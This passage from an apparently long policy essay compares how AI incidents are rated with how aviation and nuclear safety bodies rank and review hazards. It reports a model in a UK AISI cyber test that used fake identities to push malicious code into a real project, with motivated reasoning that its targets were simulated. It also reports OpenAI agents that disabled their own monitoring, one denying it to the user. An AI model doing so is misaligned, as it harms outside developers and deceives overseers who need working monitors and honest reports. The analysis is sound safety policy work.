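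The official wording was less consistent than this suggests. The three US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a separate notice the same day that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The NSA may have been describing how bad the harm could be, while the joint announcement described how soon it might come. A weakness might eventually expose bank records or state secrets even if nobody can exploit it this year. It could still call for quick action, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them later. A single severity score would hide this difference, so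 raters would do better to record harm and urgency separately.

Agreement was easier here than it would be for most alignment problems, partly because experts can check a result in cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green described how this works in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Green, 2026), written in July about earlier discoveries by Anthropic. If an attack works completely, its discoverer can share the code so that anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check. A computer-verified proof can help, but an expert may still have to check that it proves the right statement. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which kind of result they found in the cases they announced in December, but either kind is easier to settle than whether a model meant to deceive someone.

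The companies also had outside judges with no AI product to protect. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed", so rating them as serious did not imply that Anthropic or OpenAI had built something badly. The post-quantum standards already provided a remedy, and agreeing that the problem was serious meant bringing forward work that both companies had planned anyway.

The public still has to take much of the judgement on trust. The Rupture Brief points out that the companies did not disclose whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the branch of mathematics that bitcoin's transaction signatures rely on. The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so one company's discovery may not confirm the other's. They were not entirely disinterested either, since they used the statement to defend their own practice of testing models for such abilities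 and to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Two assessments of the same attack

The attack on outsiders by an Anthropic model, cited earlier as a serious incident without harm, is closer to the kind of problem a joint safety body would have to rate. It happened in July 2026, while UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

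UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. UK AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity. A body that adds up severity scores would therefore have to decide whether to score actions, runs or whole episodes. Otherwise, one long attack might count for more than several short ones that were just as dangerous.

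On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation. The two largely agreed on the facts but used different criteria. UK AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause real harm and looked at what stopped the agents. In several cases the agents nearly succeeded and were stopped by an alert human rather than by a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

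Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which covered both investigations, Anthropic compared the episode with earlier ones on how far the model had overstepped its task and how dishonest it had been. It judged the episode about as severe overall as one it had disclosed on 9 September, which came from a different test. It considered the overreach somewhat less severe, because Mythos 5 had first tried permitted methods and a mistake in the set-up had made success "very difficult, if not impossible". It considered the dishonesty worse, and had never seen this kind of manipulation of real people in an earlier incident or in its own tests.

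The worst conduct doesn't always cause the most harm. Suppose one cashier forges a signature to steal £5 and another miscounts and loses £500. The second cost the shop more, but the owner would worry more about giving the first the keys to the safe. An AI model's conduct is informative in the same way, because the next version may have better tools and more access. But judging conduct means establishing what the model was trying to do and what it believed, which is much harder than establishing what it damaged.

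Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and part of the exercise. Its conduct looks less bad if it really believed that, and the two organisations had different evidence on whether it did. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI tested this in simulated copies of the exercise and found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's mistaken justifications often implied that the target was simulated and never that it was real, whereas ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions.

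UK AISI thought this pattern could indicate "motivated reasoning", in which the model adopts whatever conclusion lets it continue. But it could not confirm this without further experiments and information it lacked about the model's training. Anthropic, which has that information, had already listed motivated reasoning in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) as one of two alignment issues behind this incident and an earlier group of incidents. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

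Anthropic's emphasis had changed over the summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its first response, which focused on the testing procedure and called for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". By the end of August it blamed both poor operational security and the two alignment issues, and in October it graded the model's dishonesty. A joint safety body that had asked for a rating in the first week might have got a milder one. Such a body could make early ratings provisional and set a date for reviewing them.

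The investigators also tested what would have made the model act differently. Anthropic replayed the episode many times without real internet access. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the episode. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that it was dealing with real developers. UK AISI found that the model kept taking unsanctioned actions even as edits made it clearer that the target was a real person.

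Judging by the 83% and 13% figures alone, Mythos 5 seems to mostly hold back once it considers the harm. UK AISI's result is less reassuring, but the experiments do not necessarily conflict. Noticing a possible harm before starting is different from learning about it halfway through, and a sentence in the model's own reasoning may influence it more than a fact about the target. Anthropic also acknowledged that its replays might not match the original environment and that it relied partly on automated classifiers it could not fully check by hand.

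Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed most clearly about newer models, which attacked much less often. In Anthropic's replays, newer Claude models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI pointed out that newer Anthropic models also remarked more often that they might be in a test. This left it unclear whether the models were better behaved or more suspicious of being tested. Raters who accept that the models are better behaved could treat the problem as largely fixed, but if the models are more suspicious, the problem may still be there and be harder to see.

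Neither organisation was a neutral judge, because Anthropic was assessing its own model and UK AISI was assessing an incident in its own test. UK AISI acknowledged that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had let the agents use the internet and, in some runs, had wrongly told them that the intended solution was off limits. The incorrect instructions did not fully excuse the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model seems to treat its situation as a simulation. This would prevent a developer from dismissing a bad result on that ground alone.

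Outside review may help with both conflicts of interest. Bot Mutiny reported that UK AISI is sharing transcripts and access with METR. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR about its earlier incidents, initially for eight weeks. According to Anthropic's assessment of those incidents, METR gets wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the incident period, and to employees, who may share confidential information. A joint safety body would need similar access to judge what a model was trying to do.

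### OpenAI's "benign" cases

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened a system that watches for misbehaviour. One agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team, and another removed the monitoring from a program and told the user it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not consider the cases its most severe.

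"Benign" describes why the agents may have acted, which is a poor guide to how serious the result could be. UK AISI gave a similar explanation for Mythos 5, saying that it had pursued its assigned task persistently and found routes that nobody intended. UK AISI still treated that incident as serious because of what the behaviour could have caused. By that standard, OpenAI's cases might rate fairly high. Companies use monitoring to notice other faults, so an agent that switches it off for a harmless reason could still hide something much worse. The second agent's false denial would also count against it on Anthropic's measure of dishonesty.

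| Case | Who judged it | What they mainly considered | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's attack on a software project | UK AISI | Potential harm and how narrowly people prevented it | Serious, although it found no real-world harm |
| The same attack | Anthropic | Overreach and dishonesty, compared with earlier cases | About as severe as the case it disclosed on 9 September, with worse dishonesty |
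| Two agents weakening their own monitoring | OpenAI | Why the agents may have done it | Possibly "benign", and not among its most severe cases |

OpenAI may have had good reasons for its rating, such as other safeguards that kept working. But the three organisations would have to rate both episodes on potential harm, overreach and dishonesty before anyone could compare "serious" with "benign". Without those ratings, a reader might assume that the organisations had used the same scale and rated OpenAI's cases lower on it.

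### What employees' signatures show

Employees of competing companies sometimes agree about a danger while the companies themselves make no commitment. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several safety organisations signed a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to study and try to preserve people's ability to spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. A much larger group, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

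The letter is useful evidence because many of its signers work with unreleased models, and they publicly supported a measure that could slow their own employers' business. But people who would give a joint safety body different severity ratings can still support the same request. One signer might think a catastrophe is likely, another might think it very unlikely but want the tools ready in case, and a third might mainly worry about losing a race to a less careful competitor.

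Readers can also learn little from the number of signatures about the people who did not sign. Suppose that 1,100 of the 11,000 employees who could have signed the letter did so. The other 9,900 might include people who disagreed, people who feared trouble at work and people who never saw it. When a body decides by consensus, a member's silence means that it will let the decision pass, but silence about an open letter has no such agreed meaning.

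Companies can sign letters too, and their signatures carry more authority because a company can change its own products and budgets. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called for "collective action" to protect services such as hospitals and water treatment plants. As with the copying of models, the danger came from outside attackers, and it would be harder to get 100 companies to sign a warning about their own software. Some of the companies that signed also sell security products.

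Staff views about their own company's models usually reach the public indirectly. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. "Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and the employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. A company could find out how common the view is by asking everyone who works with a model the same question in an anonymous survey, then publishing the spread of answers and the number of people who did not reply. Medicine has more formal methods for collecting expert judgements.

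Even employees who shared these doubts disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company committed to stopping at a particular rating.

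## Aviation: ranking hazards from pooled data

AI companies have mostly judged problems one at a time and by their own criteria. In US aviation, a joint safety body called the Commercial Aviation Safety Team has a written procedure for judging safety problems. Since the late 1990s, its members have used it to turn accident reports into a ranked list of remedies, which they then pay for and carry out.

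### Who set the team up, and who belongs to it

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. The White House responded with a commission under Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997 the commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and urged government and industry to plan the cut together. Government and industry formed the team that year. In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, an analyst at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who took part in the work, recalls that agreeing to cooperate was easy but deciding how to do it was tough.

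The members include Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline trade associations, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense also belong. One co-chair comes from industry and the other from government. Each organisation sends senior officials who can commit it to specific actions, so the other members can expect action after a meeting.

The team decides by consensus and expects every member to support its decisions. Taking part is voluntary. Members can speak in confidence, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

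Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the team includes the regulator, which hears the whole argument and can make an agreed remedy a rule for airlines outside the team as well. The pilots' unions have a different interest from the companies because their members are on board when something goes wrong.

### How the team ranks remedies

The team began with the types of accident that killed the most people, which were controlled flight into terrain, loss of control in the air, and accidents during approach and landing. In controlled flight into terrain, pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually at night or in cloud. The ranking depends on which accidents are pooled. TR News reported that flying into terrain was the main cause of deaths worldwide, while loss of control was the biggest problem in the United States.

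For each type of accident, a joint analysis team studies a set of well-documented cases. It lays out each one as a sequence of events and marks what people did wrong or failed to do, including problems the official investigators may not have mentioned. It then proposes remedies for each problem. The terrain team proposed 106, the landing team 192 and the loss-of-control team 292.

No industry could carry out hundreds of remedies at once, so the team scores them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) sets out the formula:

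priority score = overall effectiveness × feasibility

*Overall effectiveness* runs from 0 to 6. The analysis team sets it by judging how well the remedy could have prevented each of the accidents it studied. *Feasibility* runs from 1 to 3, and a second team, the implementation team, sets it by averaging scores on six questions:

- Technical: can anyone actually do it?
- Financial: can the members find the money?
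- Operational: will it fit into the existing system and produce results?
- Schedule: can they finish it in the time available?
- Regulatory: can they avoid a lengthy rule-making process?
- Social: will the public accept it?

Working groups of three or four specialists give the first feasibility scores. The whole implementation team then reviews and revises them until it reaches consensus.

One hypothetical remedy for landing accidents adds an item to the pilots' checklist. It would help only a little, so its effectiveness is 2.0, but it scores 2 on the regulatory feasibility question and 3 on the other five, for an average feasibility of 2.83. A second hypothetical remedy redesigns part of the flight controls. Its effectiveness is 4.0, but it scores 2 on the technical feasibility question and 1 on the other five, for an average of 1.17.

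| Remedy | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checklist item | 2.0 | 2.83 | 5.7 |
| Redesigned flight controls | 4.0 | 1.17 | 4.7 |

In 2001 the team gave priority to remedies that scored 5.1 or more. The checklist item would have met this threshold but the redesign would not, even though the redesign is twice as effective. The formula therefore favours cheap, quick remedies. The team partly corrected for this by considering research projects separately, so that a low short-term score would not rule them out. It also added lower-scoring remedies to approved projects when doing so took little extra time or money.

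Still, keeping the two scores apart lets an airline that dislikes an expensive remedy mark it down for cost without pretending that it wouldn't work. An AI company could similarly concede that a fault is serious while arguing that a proposed fix would take a year.

The cutoff is also a judgement. For a later study of pilots who lost track of their aircraft's position or speed, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) used a cutoff of 4.7. The team looked for a natural gap in the scores and a reasonable balance between design, training and airline operations. It also wanted to keep about the same share of remedies as earlier teams had, and checked that it understood everything above the cutoff. These reasons are sensible, but the team chose the number after seeing which remedies it would exclude, so a member could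 argue for a cutoff just above the score of a remedy it did not want to pay for.

In the landing study, the team sorted the 192 remedies into 20 groups, of which 13 contained at least one remedy above the cutoff. Earlier projects covered several of these groups, and the team sent one to research. That left five new projects, on aircraft design, crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance and safety culture. Each project had a list of actions, with a deadline and a responsible organisation for each. Before the team gave final approval, members confirmed that they would provide the people and money.

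A permanent data group then tracks what members have done. It weights each past accident by severity and estimates how much each project reduces the risk of a similar one. Members argue little about severity at this stage because the death tolls of past accidents are known.

### Where the data come from, and who may see them

Accident reports become scarcer as flying gets safer, so the team also needs airlines to share their near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

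The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then puts many reports in a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

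Many airlines also run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report and tries to agree on what to do about it. If the committee accepts a report, the employee normally gets training or advice instead of punishment. The FAA's reason is that it does not want operators to hide honest mistakes for fear of punishment, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2016).

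Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have pooled such reports with data from aircraft flight recorders and air traffic control in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Flight Safety Foundation's *New CAST Charter* (2011) put the program's coverage of US commercial aviation at 92%. Analysts can look in the pooled data for patterns that no single airline could see.

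| Source | Who sees the details | What others see |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | NASA staff, until they remove the names | Anonymous reports, open to the public |
| An airline's reporting scheme | The airline, the union and the FAA | Combined findings |
| ASIAS | Analysts working under the participants' rules | Each airline can compare its own record with the industry's as a whole |

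US law lets the FAA withhold volunteered safety information from the public. The FAA must first find, among other things, that publication would discourage people from volunteering it, according to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*. Hospitals have similar legal protection for their safety reports.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed extending this secrecy to the US Aviation Safety Team, a new body that grew out of the ASIAS board and now coordinates the older teams. Under the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team* (2025), the protection would last indefinitely and would cover problems under investigation and whether a particular company had carried out a remedy the team recommended. It would not cover evidence of crime, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA could still publish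 anonymous totals.

Secrecy about remedies is harder to defend than secrecy about raw reports. Passengers might want to know, for example, that their airline agreed to fit a warning device and hasn't done so five years later.

### Rating an event in which nobody was hurt

A working group on aviation risk, ARMS (2008), used a fictitious example to show the problem with rating events by their outcome. An airliner with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of a runway because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes. The only damage is a few blown tyres. The group asked, "Severity of what?" Raters could judge the tyres, an overrun that injures some passengers, or the worst case, in which everyone dies.

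The group developed a method called Event Risk Classification, in which raters answer two questions about an event. If it had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? A barrier is anything that prevents an accident or limits its harm. Nisula (2010) gives the example of fire in an aircraft lavatory, where the barriers include a smoking ban, a smoke detector, a fire-resistant container and an extinguisher. If someone smokes anyway and the detector fails, the remaining barriers are the container and the extinguisher.

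The answers lead to a score:

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident could have followed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

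Suppose raters decide that the airliner with weak brakes could credibly have had an accident that killed one or two people, and that only minimal barriers remained because it had almost run out of runway. The event would score 100. If the pilots had noticed the weak brakes before take-off, the event might have scored 10, since they could have stayed on the ground.

ICAO (2024), the UN's civil aviation agency, explains in its guide to the method that the second question replaces the usual one about likelihood. Raters only have to examine what was left to stop this particular event from getting worse, not guess how often brakes fail across the whole industry. Europe's official classification scheme follows the same principle.

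Raters can still disagree, and the scale magnifies their disagreements. Each step up in accident severity multiplies the score by about five. If one rater chooses "major" and "limited" and another chooses "catastrophic" and "minimal", their answers are only one step apart on each question, but their scores are 21 and 500.

UK AISI asked much the same two questions about the attack by Claude Mythos 5. The barrier question works quite well for AI. The remaining barriers were weak if an alert person stopped an agent by chance, and strong if the agent had no working internet connection. The accident question is much harder, because experts disagree about what a model that deceives its users could eventually cause, whereas people in aviation know what happens when an airliner leaves a runway at speed.

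### How much safer flying became

People usually cite an 83% fall in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation from 1998 to 2008 as evidence of the team's success. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports this figure and credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The FAA account that NHTSA published was less careful and said that the team had reduced the risk by 83% through its cooperative approach.

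Matthews gives a lower figure, 73% by the autumn of 2007, which comes from the team's own model. The data group estimated how much of the risk represented by accidents from 1987 to 2000 would be removed by the team's projects, given how far members had carried out those projects.

For example, suppose the record contains three accidents. The first two killed everyone on board, so each has a weight of 1. The third killed half the people on board, so it has a weight of 0.5. The data group estimates that the projects would cut the chance of a repeat by 80% for the first, 70% for the second and 40% for the third. The projects would then remove 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2, or 1.7, of a total risk of 2.5, which is 68%.

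The 73% is therefore partly a forecast, made by people from the organisation that had chosen the projects. Comparing it with the 83% also does not show how much of the actual fall the team caused, because some of its projects overlapped with regulation. For example, the team promoted equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA made such equipment compulsory for airliners in the same period. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with safer ones.

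Luck probably contributed as well. Government and industry created the team after an unusually bad run of crashes, and better years tend to follow such a run whatever anyone does. The team reduced this problem by using ten years of accidents as its baseline, rather than only the bad years.

The team probably still deserves much of the credit. It aimed its projects at the accident types that killed the most people, and the FAA says the traditional common causes, including flying into terrain, have since virtually disappeared. The team estimated that its plan cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and would save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Even if the actual saving were a tenth of that, the plan would have paid for itself within about eight years.

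The 2014 study also found that the benefits of its 11 new projects were six to ten times their cost. This calculation valued each life at $9.1 million, which put the cost of a crash that killed everyone on board at about $1 billion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a single faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

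Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" on the scale that regulators use to approve aircraft, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. US rules forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have forced Boeing to add a second sensor or some other safeguard.

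The Commercial Aviation Safety Team had identified the general problem long before. One of the five projects it approved in 2001 was meant to ensure that flight-critical systems could tolerate a fault and that manufacturers tested them under realistic conditions. The team also wanted regulators to treat any change to such a system as a major change unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. A Boeing engineer sat on the group that wrote the plan. But the remedy was guidance, and applying it depended on whether a manufacturer recognised that a particular system was critical.

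Pooled data could hardly have helped before the first crash. The MAX had been in service for less than 18 months, MCAS was new, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, so pilots wouldn't have known to report it. The one clear near miss came the evening before the crash, when a different crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, switched off the motor that was moving the nose down, and landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

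After the first crash, the FAA had better evidence, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, but the second crash happened before Boeing had finished.

The MAX crashes show a limit of ranking hazards by past accidents, since a new design has no accident record. They don't show that the team's scoring is wrong, because approving aircraft was never its job. The lack of a record matters more for AI than for aviation, because an aircraft type may fly for decades while AI companies replace their best models several times a year. A joint safety body for AI would have to rely heavily on developers' own ratings of new models, and developers can make the same kind of optimistic assumption that Boeing made about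 pilots.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

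In this case the data existed. FlightGlobal reported that investigators had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In each event, and there were about 13 a day, the two aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, or about one every two weeks, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

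A helicopter route ran along the river underneath the path of aircraft landing on one runway. Even when a helicopter kept to its height limit, an airliner might pass only about 75 feet above it. The closest events would have been easy to rate under Event Risk Classification. The most credible accident was a collision that killed everyone, and little remained to prevent it except the pilots seeing each other and the controller's warnings. With the remaining barriers rated "minimal", each event would have scored 500.

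The NTSB concluded that the FAA had put the helicopter route too close to the landing path, had failed to review helicopter routes and the available data regularly, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes this finding on the probable cause. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the FAA had received repeated warnings as well as data showing that the risk was increasing. The Board also found failures in the Army's risk management.

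The events were not simple to count. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the Board that ASIAS had supplied the first estimates and that later ones conflicted with them. The NTSB had to set up a separate group to determine which data could have revealed the danger, who had access to them and how they were used before the accident. The total also falls from 15,214 to 85 under a stricter definition of "close".

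But 85 very close approaches should have been enough to prompt a review. One possible reason they did not is that thousands of close approaches had ended safely, which can make a dangerous arrangement look safe. The FAA had also designed the route and ran the control tower, so it was judging its own work. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB cited events that had all happened before it, called the arrangement an "intolerable risk to aviation safety" and asked the FAA to close that part of the route permanently whenever airliners were using the runway, Flying reported.

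A threshold for review, set in advance, might have helped. Suppose the FAA had promised to review any route with more than ten very close approaches in a year and to publish its decision within 60 days. This route averaged about 26 a year, so it would have needed a review about five months into the period that the NTSB examined. An AI safety body could set a similar rule for near misses, such as requiring a joint review whenever agents from any two members get past the same kind of safeguard.

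The new US Aviation Safety Team addresses part of this problem. Members enter possible hazards in a national registry, and the team checks them and assigns those that need action to one of the older teams, so that somebody is responsible for each. However, entering a hazard and carrying out a remedy are both voluntary, and the FAA's proposal doesn't set a number of near misses that would require action. The FAA also chooses one of the team's two chairs, which may be a problem when the hazard is a route the FAA designed.

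## Nuclear power: inspection by peers and an international severity scale

Nuclear power has separate systems for grading plants and rating events. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electricity companies set up, judges how well each nuclear plant operates. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates how serious an event was. A badly run plant can go years without an accident, so it may get INPO's worst grade while having little to report on INES.

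### Why the companies agreed to inspect each other

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulator's rules was not enough. It urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

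Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the companies, whose survival depended on the worst operator among them because another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, including the well-run ones. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan later had this kind of effect, halting an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and spurring Germany to close its plants (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

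The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought oil companies were in the same position. It concluded that an industry's reputation, "and perhaps its viability, ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

Like nuclear companies, AI companies may suffer from each other's accidents, but they have more to lose by helping a rival. In 1979 most US electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so they could teach a neighbour to run a reactor better without losing customers. An AI company that helps a competitor fix a model may lose customers to it.

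### How an evaluation works

Around 1990, INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, a visiting team usually has about 20 members, including peer evaluators who work at other companies' plants. The team watches operators and maintenance crews and compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives, which are stricter than the regulations. INPO doesn't prescribe how a company should meet these objectives.

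For each objective, an evaluator writes down what the team saw, what is wrong and what the company should do about it. The team then presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. At one plant in 1985, the team found that supervisors did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching, and recommended that they watch the work more often.

INPO also grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the grades from the public but announces them at a conference of the industry's chief executives. A chief executive who might ignore a critical report from engineers has to sit among his peers while they learn that his plant is one of the worst in the country.

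A bad grade also makes insurance more expensive for a plant, because the industry's collective insurance company considers grades when setting premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO can return early, check on progress between evaluations, and press a company to act. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. The chemical industry's voluntary programme began without such sanctions.

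INPO has no legal authority to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, does. The NRC stations inspectors at each plant. Under the rules GAO described in 1991, the inspectors had to read every INPO report, check that it broadly matched what they had seen, and make sure the company had told the NRC about any significant safety problem. They could not keep a copy or use the report as grounds for action. These rules let INPO write frankly without giving companies a way to hide serious faults from the regulator.

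The public learned less as a result. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a warning because INPO had already alerted the plants in private. One case concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. These cases were few compared with the roughly 90 warnings the NRC published each year, but GAO still recommended that it publish such warnings whether or not INPO had sent its own. In 1993 a project of the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

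### Peach Bottom: years of private warnings

A bad grade can achieve little when a chief executive rejects it, as happened at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, one of the two executives INPO had been warning, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

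| Evaluation | INPO's judgement |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | Clear evidence of declining performance |
| December 1985 | Grade 5, with "unacceptably low" standards |
| October 1986 | Grade 4, after improvement in some areas |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 again, with many of the same problems |

Besides giving grades, INPO raised its concerns directly with executives. After the 1985 evaluation, Pate wrote to the chief executive about management's defensive attitude. A small team returned in April 1986 to check on progress. That month Pate also met the two executives privately about an error in moving the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met the chief executive in November.

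On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's routine inspections had revealed this. General Electric engineers, whom the company had placed on each shift to make the operators more professional, reported it to management and, when that didn't help, to the NRC.

The company later interviewed staff and heard worse allegations, including that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Staff also described video games and paper-ball fights. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision and low standards, but a team on a short, prearranged visit will rarely see how people behave in the middle of the night. Similarly, an AI company's staff may learn things about a model's everyday behaviour that no visiting evaluator would see.

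Even after the shutdown, the company and INPO disagreed about the cause. Senior managers blamed the plant and pointed out that their other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. INPO blamed head office and thought Limerick was the exception. Austin told Pate that an outside consultant had found no fault with head office. The next day the consultant's president told Pate the opposite and said he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier.

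In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the interviews. Pate phoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. After a long argument, Austin let one INPO manager read the interviews at head office. Members of a joint safety body should agree on this kind of access when they join, because a member in trouble has a strong reason to refuse it.

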